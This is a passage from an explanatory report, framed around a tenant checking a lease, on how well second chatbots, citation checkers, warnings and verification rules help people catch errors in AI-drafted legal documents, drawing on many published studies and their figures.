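A flag from either list-then-check method is well worth following up, since most flagged documents are incomplete. A clean report is much weaker evidence that a document is complete. If the tenant signed because of a clean report, she could end up worse off than if she had never run the check, because she might otherwise have asked someone. A checker with the same 2.7% false-alarm rate would need to catch about 88% of incomplete documents to reduce the chance that a document with a clean report is incomplete to 5%.

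## Does checking with an independent model find what the first one missed?

The tenant could also show her clause to a second chatbot from a different company. This would help only if the second catches faults that the first misses, and two models trained on much the same text may miss the same faults.

### What a second checker can add

Suppose a set of contracts has 100 faulty clauses, and each of two checkers finds 60 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker finds 60% of the 40 faults that the first one missed. That adds 24, so together they find 84. If both miss the same 40, the total stays at 60.

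Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. They apply it to two models that both accept the same false claim, and it works equally well for two checkers that both pass the same faulty clause. If the checkers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the faults, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

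where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. When both miss 40%, this comes to 0.16 + 0.24$\rho$.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 72 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |

A second checker also adds false alarms. Suppose each checker wrongly flags 10% of the 900 sound clauses, and all their mistakes are unrelated. The reader can then follow up every flagged clause or only those that both checkers flagged.

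| Clauses the reader follows up | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a single checker | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Flagged by either of two | 84 | 171 | 33% |
| Flagged by both | 36 | 9 | 80% |

Following up every flag finds the most faults but means sorting through 255 clauses. Following up only the flags both models agree on takes much less work but misses 64 of the 100 faults.

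### Planted errors in scientific papers

The most direct test of pooling used scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, including statistical mistakes and unsupported claims about causes. The first batch was too easy to find, so Litvak made some of the later errors by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. General-purpose models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, reviewed the altered papers. The table shows some of the results.

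| System | Planted errors found | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All general-purpose models pooled | 91 | |
| All systems pooled | 93 | |

Together, the general-purpose models found 20 more errors than the best system alone, and each model cost well under a dollar per paper. Refine.ink, which cost about $50 per paper, found more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. But the two commercial tools together found only two errors that all the general-purpose models had missed.

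Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs produced no new findings. Different settings might have produced more variety, but the result suggests that asking the same chatbot again is much less useful than asking a different one.

Even so, the systems tended to miss the same errors. Litvak's leaderboard has eleven entries, some of them versions of the same model. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Instead, every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that either was missing.

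Litvak didn't measure how many of the eleven entries' 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, were false alarms. The original papers had faults too, so a comment that matched no planted error could still have been correct. Litvak also used a model to decide which comments matched the planted errors, and only spot-checked the results. The gain from pooling is large enough that some marking mistakes wouldn't erase it, but differences of a few errors between systems mean little.

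Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms in *To Err Is Human*. They had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then review its own list to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed that 263 (83%) were real. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had written. The checker found 60% of these overall, but the rate was 67% for mistakes in mathematics and 54% for wrong cross-references.

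The 83% figure probably wouldn't hold for a mostly sound lease. Bianchi and colleagues chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already reported a potentially serious mistake. In a document with few real faults, false alarms would make up a larger share of the mistakes it reported.

Their second pass could remove findings but not add any, so it couldn't recover the 40% of planted mistakes that the system missed. Having models debate each other may also help remove false findings. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) reports that a debate procedure cut fabricated detections in contracts by 45%, though in a single run with one underlying model. A second checker has to read the document independently to find what the first one missed, so the tenant should paste in the clause without the first chatbot's comments.

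### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

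Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A different brand name also doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

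These results come from models that are now old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

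$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

On every set of sentences, a majority vote of the nine models did little or no better than the best single model. On one set, the vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best model 71.8%. On another, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the "errors" the models shared may be reasonable readings.

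This result is compatible with the large gain from pooling in Litvak's test because the two tests measure success differently. In a vote, one correct model loses to eight wrong ones. Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, which assumes that someone can pick out the right comment from hundreds of others.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time on a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Someone who always knew which model to believe could have reached 96.7%. Chen tested four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question, and the best achieved about 9% of that possible gain. In one method, GPT-5-mini chose after reading a summary of every model's strengths, and it picked the overall best model for every question.

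Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they all share. Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. That was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Every model also failed the same 12.7% of hard science questions when they were asked without answer options.

### When agreement is evidence

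Suppose 30% of leases are faulty, and each checker catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If one checker finds nothing wrong, the chance that the lease is faulty falls to 16%. If a second checker also finds nothing wrong, the chance falls to 8% when their mistakes are unrelated and to about 12% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. If the two checkers always give the same verdict, the chance stays at 16%.

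The calculation depends heavily on how good the checkers are. Two checkers that each catch only 10 of 100 omissions will catch at most 20 between them. General requests to find omissions worked about that badly on clinical notes, so even if two chatbots reported no omissions, the tenant's notice period could easily still be missing.

The two checkers' accuracy can matter more than whether they come from different families. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. When they read the models' judgments from internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. A weak chatbot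 from another company may therefore be a worse second checker than a strong one from the same company.

The best evidence on contracts comes from Arbel and Hoffman, who repeated their masked-clause experiment with six models and 119 recent commercial contracts. In that test, agreement among the models was a good sign that they were right. All six chose the same term in 89 contracts, and they were right in 87 of those (98%) and wrong in two. The models' average accuracy was 87%.

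The models' errors were still strongly correlated (0.54 on average), and all six models were wrong about the same five contracts. An exploratory review, done with a model's help, found that the clause in each of those contracts reversed the usual commercial or legal rule. For example, one let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models offers "replication rather than independent verification". The models were predicting clauses rather than finding faults, but the result suggests that agreement between models is least reliable when a deal or a local rule is unusual.

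Agreement between repeated answers from one model can be much weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to difficult science questions, each asked 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would get more of these questions right. Ding still found a weak link between consistency and accuracy across all the models and tests. This fits with Kalai and colleagues' experiment, in which declining to answer when two attempts disagreed reduced errors. Asking a chatbot the same question again is useful mainly when its answer changes, which warns the user that it may be wrong.

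Gorbett and colleagues propose asking a model about a claim and its opposite separately, which can reveal errors without an answer key. If a model answers yes both when asked whether 61 is less than 72 and when asked whether it is more, one answer must be wrong. The tenant could ask in separate conversations whether the clause requires the landlord to give notice and whether it lets him enter without notice. Two yeses would expose a mistake, but a model that is consistently wrong would pass. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers.

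### Tests on contracts

Researchers have tested individual models on contracts more often than pairs of models. *Better Call CLAUSE* created more than 7,500 altered contracts with planted faults, including ambiguous terms, contradictions and omissions. Some faults conflicted with other parts of the contract and others with the law. In the simplest task, a model received the original and the altered contract and had to determine whether there was a discrepancy.

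The table shows results for legally significant omissions in one of the two contract collections. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | about 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | about 88% |

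Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 92% detection rate, but it flagged nearly everything. Three of the four models flagged unaltered contracts more often than altered ones, which is worse than guessing and could mean that the prompts or labels were flawed.

In a harder task, the models saw only the altered contract and had to locate each fault, explain it and, for legal faults, cite the law it broke. Even the best model's citations matched the right law less than 14% of the time. With an example in the prompt, the models missed fewer faults but reported more false ones. Other models graded the explanations, giving average scores of 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. A lay reader can judge an explanation's clarity much more easily than its completeness.

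All four models were small or already ageing when the benchmark appeared in 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what a leading model can do now.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic skill, finding a clause that is in the contract. Nineteen models, most of them from around mid-2025, answered questions about 41 kinds of clauses, such as renewal terms, in 102 commercial contracts. They had to quote the relevant text or answer "no related clause". GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shared the best F1 score, 0.64.

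Both models wrongly answered "no related clause" about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate reached 31% for one open model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was only 0.50, so it must often have quoted text when the contract had no related clause, or quoted only part of the right clause.

Someone looking for omissions needs a model that can detect when a contract doesn't answer the question. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, ran an older and much smaller model on the same 102 contracts, which returned text for 45% of the questions that had no answer. If the tenant's lease had no notice requirement and she asked such a model for it, the model might well quote a clause about something else.

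This is still difficult for newer models, and asking again doesn't necessarily help. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a statement. It used 93 contracts and asked a model each question twelve times. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 90% of the time when the contract supported the statement, but 73% of the time when the contract did not mention it. For 7 of the 42 statements that the contracts did not mention, it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times. Jev did this for 13 of them.

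Good results on planted errors may also fail to carry over to real contract review, because planted errors are usually evident from the text, while a well-drafted clause can still be bad for the person who signs it. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a model for Japanese law that had extra training in spotting contract problems. In the test, the model received a client's situation and one clause from the other side, and its advice was compared with points from the official commentary on government model contracts. The model raised only 24% of those points. Many of the points concerned consequences for a start-up company, such as the effect on a later sale or stock market listing.

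### Does the author's name change the verdict?

A checker could also go easier on a document because of who seems to have written it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested this with two open models and 165 papers submitted to an AI conference. The models reviewed each paper in three versions: one without author details, one with affiliations to leading universities, and one with affiliations to invented, obscure-sounding institutions. Alharbi had planted 145 errors across 55 of the papers and confirmed that a reader could detect them.

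The affiliations didn't measurably change the scores or the number of errors found. This suggests that a chatbot wouldn't be less critical of a lease if told that a famous law firm wrote it, though Alharbi notes that earlier studies of model reviewers did find such a bias. The result doesn't conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models rate their own answers higher, because people, not the models, wrote these papers.

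However, the models may not have examined the papers closely to begin with. They found only 12% of the planted errors, and 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check claims against the results and figures. When Alharbi reversed a trend in a paper's text, describing a fall in accuracy where the tables showed a rise, neither model detected the error without that instruction. The models also gave clearly rejected papers average scores of at least 7 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.4. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received.

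Both models in Alharbi's test are older than the ones in Litvak's, which probably explains much of the gap between 12% and 71%. The two tests also used different planted errors and different kinds of papers. A user who uses a free or outdated chatbot as the second checker could get a review closer to those in Alharbi's test.

### Who settles a disagreement?

If the tenant's second chatbot answers that the clause needs 24 hours' written notice and the first still answers that the clause is sound, she knows what to check but not which answer is right. She can't decide by comparing confidence scores, since the wrong answer may have the higher score, or by choosing the better-written explanation.

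She might ask a third model to decide, but a model judge makes errors too. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another's answers against its own, it accepts wrong answers that they share and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Karp and colleagues found that model graders often disagreed with Poland's official examiners.

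Alharbi had a model act as an editor. It read the full paper and two model-written reviews, then accepted or rejected the paper. Its decisions were the same as those of a rule that accepted every paper with an average review score of at least 6, so reading the paper itself apparently added nothing.

If a checker reported 12 faults in the tenant's lease and 83% were real, about two would be false, and she would have no easy way to tell which. Pooling several checkers would probably find more real faults but would also give her more false ones to sort through. She could start with the faults that two chatbots reported separately, as long as she didn't treat the rest as harmless, since the one useful warning about notice might come from a single chatbot.

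She can make the dispute easier to settle by asking each chatbot what would prove it right. A claim like "section 12 of the tenancy statute requires 24 hours' written notice" is easier to check than "the clause is unfair" because she can look it up. If the first chatbot answers that section 12 covers only commercial property, she can check that too. She would then be relying on the statute, or on a housing adviser who knows it, rather than on whichever chatbot argued better.

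## Which source checks, warnings and lessons help people catch errors?

Suppose the tenant asks the second chatbot for its legal source, and it cites section 12 of the tenancy statute. Before relying on that, she needs to confirm that section 12 exists, requires 24 hours' written notice, is still in force, and covers her kind of tenancy. She will need more help with some of these checks than with others.

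| What to confirm | What a lay reader can do | What software can do | When it takes a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Search an official or free database | Look up every citation | When only a paid database holds the source |
| It says what the document claims | Search it for a quotation, or read a short section | Match quotations and judge support, with errors | When the point depends on a whole judgment |
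| It still applies | Look for current official guidance | List later decisions, mostly in paid services | When amendments, exceptions or later cases matter |

### Does the authority exist?

This check is easy where a country has a free and nearly complete database. Canada has CanLII, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal as saying that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, free databases have gaps, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query.

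Gaps in CourtListener also cause false alarms in automatic checkers. When Liu and colleagues tested several checkers on genuine citations missing from the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it searched elsewhere more often. But all the checkers except the one built on the smallest model caught more than 80% of the nonexistent cases.

Finding a case in a legal database doesn't always prove that it is real. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached a copy of one of ChatGPT's invented cases to his 2023 decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially included the invented case's full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days, and both now put a notice above decisions that discuss invented citations.

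### Does it say what the document claims?

A lay reader can check a quotation by searching for it in the source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that attributed a sentence about lawyers' duties to a real case that does not contain it. Searching the case for that sentence would have exposed the error. Readers can't check a paraphrase this way because they have no exact words to search for.

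Clearbrief, a commercial product, checks quotations and scores how well each sentence is supported by its source, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025). Independent tests of such products are hard to find, and a vendor's assurance is no defence in court. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) mentions an American lawyer who argued that they had relied on Lexis+ AI's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy" and was later fined $3,500.

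The data on general models are better. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. In the easiest version, the citation pointed to an unrelated case, and in the hardest, it pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Each model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim.

The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Most misses occurred because the page discussed the right topic without supporting the claim. Since the models were given the page, better access to databases wouldn't fix this. Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim, because legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

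Models that caught more bad citations also tended to raise more false alarms. Suppose a document has 100 citations and 10 of them point to a page that doesn't support the claim. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would find about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 12 sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would find about 4 and wrongly flag about 4. Telling the models to check that the cited page itself supports the claim raised detection on court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also increased false alarms.

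Liu and colleagues' AI checkers had to find the sources themselves. GPT-5 found 58% of the planted errors without search tools and 84% with them. But only 41% of the passages it flagged with search tools were errors, and that share would be lower in a mostly sound document. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

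These checks are also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt and hit its 30-step limit on nearly 30% of them. The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

### Does it still apply?

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. This service lists later decisions that cite the case and marks those that cast doubt on it. The best-known American citators are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. Neither Verma nor Liu and colleagues tested whether models can detect overruled cases, and Verma left out statutes, so their results are of little help in answering the tenant's question.

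In some ways a statute is easier for a tenant to check than a case. She can read one section, and a government guide for tenants may state the current rule in plain language. But she can't easily tell whether an exception elsewhere in the statute excludes her tenancy. A housing adviser who regularly handles such questions could probably answer that quickly.

None of these checks would have helped with her original clause, because it cited no sources. The other remedies are meant to make readers more alert to errors in general.

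### Teaching people where a model fails

One idea is to teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) revisited an experiment in which Mozannar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and multiple-choice questions. The lesson did not help people answer more questions correctly with the model's assistance.

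Stringham and colleagues used the same lesson but a different measure. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked about the same questions again. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

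Both results can be true, because someone may learn that a model is unreliable on a topic and still not know the right answer, as happened with the readers Steyvers and colleagues tested. The newer measure is more relevant to a tenant who can take her doubts to an adviser, while the older one is more relevant if she has to decide alone.

The evidence is thin. No comparison group saw the questions twice without the lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers recruited them after online workers in a pilot misunderstood the task or answered carelessly.

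The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures on four subjects. On questions about everyday moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they relied on warnings that didn't apply to those questions. Similarly, a tenant who has learned that chatbots get notice periods wrong might distrust a correct answer about one.

Lessons about the errors models tend to make also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5 but only one for the newer GPT-4o. As models improve, their remaining errors may be too scattered to teach as a short list.

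### Making people think before they accept an answer

Another approach is to slow people down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this before chatbots were common. In the study, 199 people tried to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and a simulated AI gave them suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see it.

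When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it right away and 48% of the time if the design slowed them down. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the slower designs, compared with 8% when they saw the suggestion right away. But people without AI found it 49% of the time, so the slower designs undid only part of the harm. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

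Later results are weaker. In a study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to document work. An AI gave 214 people a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

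In one experiment, people asked to examine assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people asked to consider "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question helped. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, which is a reason not to choose between such designs based on users' ratings.

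### Disclaimers and displays of doubt

Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a warning with two other designs in an experiment with 400 people. One highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The other gave the reasoning but left readers to infer the answer.

Participants first answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice that was wrong half the time and answered again. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

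| Design | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The other two designs made people more resistant to wrong advice, but possibly to right advice as well. Deciding first is not much protection by itself, since everyone in the first row did so and more than half still switched to wrong advice.

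The disclaimer's benefit did not carry over to a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. In that task, implying the answer instead of stating it cut the share of people who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. People also took much longer because they had to finish the calculation themselves.

Bo and colleagues warn that a disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it. Their experiment couldn't measure this because each person answered only four questions. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

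People may take a disclaimer as a reason for trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study by a school student, some of the 52 participants saw disclaimers as a sign that an AI was honest about its limits (Todkar, 2026). The placement of the disclaimer made no significant difference. But participants rated the influence of disclaimers at an average of 3.1 out of 5 even for texts that had none, so the ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do.

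A warning that appears on every answer can't help people work out which answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that hedges can help if they track the model's confidence. Links to sources can also help, because they make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues report that source links tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase it. They also point out that most studies measure only whether people accepted an answer. Few record whether people became suspicious or tried to check, so it is often unclear why a warning failed.

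### Rules that make the user responsible

Public bodies have mostly responded by asking people to declare their use of AI and vouch for the result. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, updated in February 2026, covers planning appeals and similar cases in England and Wales. Anyone who deliberately uses AI to draft, rewrite or summarise a submission should state what they used it for and what checks they made, and accept responsibility for its accuracy. They don't need to declare the use of a spellchecker. Anyone who uses AI improperly can be ordered to pay the other side's costs.

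The Inspectorate's sample statement for a resident ends with "I have checked my response and I am responsible for what it says." It doesn't explain how a resident should check a planning policy or an appeal decision. Under one of the rules, councils that use AI to summarise documents must also send the originals, because a summary might leave out something the inspector has to consider.

The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, has written instructions for chatbots that councils can adapt and put on their planning websites. Under its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, chatbots should separate policy wording from interpretation and opinion, and state when they can't confirm a policy or case. They should also keep most comments on applications to 800 to 1,000 words and add a footer telling the user to check the content. These instructions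 target the source of the errors, but they are voluntary, and a chatbot that never opens the council's page won't follow them.

Ontario requires parties in court cases to certify that every authority in their written arguments is authentic, and Canada's Federal Court requires them to disclose the use of generative AI. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That wording covers misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

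Macintosh Zheng objects that a declaration of AI use doesn't tell the judge whether the citations are real, and that people who don't know chatbots invent cases will sign a certificate in good faith. He has an interest in this argument because he is developing a citation checker, but it is sound. For example, the tenant could truthfully declare that she had read her clause and believed it was correct, even if it was wrong.

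Certificates probably work better on lawyers, who know how to check a case and risk their careers by signing falsely. A form that lists the specific checks might also remind a busy lawyer to make them. But no one seems to have studied whether these rules reduce errors. The recent fall in newly recorded court cases doesn't show that they do, because models improved over the same period. Researchers could find out by checking the citations in random samples of filings from before and after a rule took effect, and comparing them with filings from a court without the rule.

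### Is imperfect help better than none?

The people who would gain most from a chatbot's legal help are often the least able to check it. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million American federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. The timing doesn't prove AI caused the rise, but the share had been nearly flat before the release.

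Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths, to flag complaints that were probably written with AI. Among complaints drafted without a court form, the flagged ones cited more law but did worse than the others.

| Outcome | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, where a judgment favoured one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

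The difference in wins could easily be chance, and the higher dismissal rate does not show that AI harmed these people's cases. AI may have made it easier to file weak claims that would otherwise never have reached a court, and someone whose claim fails may be no worse off than someone who could not bring it. Cohen-Sasson adds that if more people file and the same share win, more people win in total, and that being heard can matter to people even when they lose. Still, he distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy, and the evidence so far is mainly of access to drafting.

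People can also do no better with a model's help than they would have done without it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a medical study in which members of the public using leading models of the time identified the relevant condition no more often than people using their ordinary resources, although the models alone did much better. In law, bad help can also lead to sanctions. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without giving people a way to check citations, those without lawyers may give up on AI, while professionals with paid databases continue to benefit from it.

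Liu and colleagues recommend free access to all case law, guidance for people without lawyers, and checking tools that the public can use. These measures would be more helpful to people who have to cite cases in court than to someone like the tenant, who needs to know what a lease should contain.
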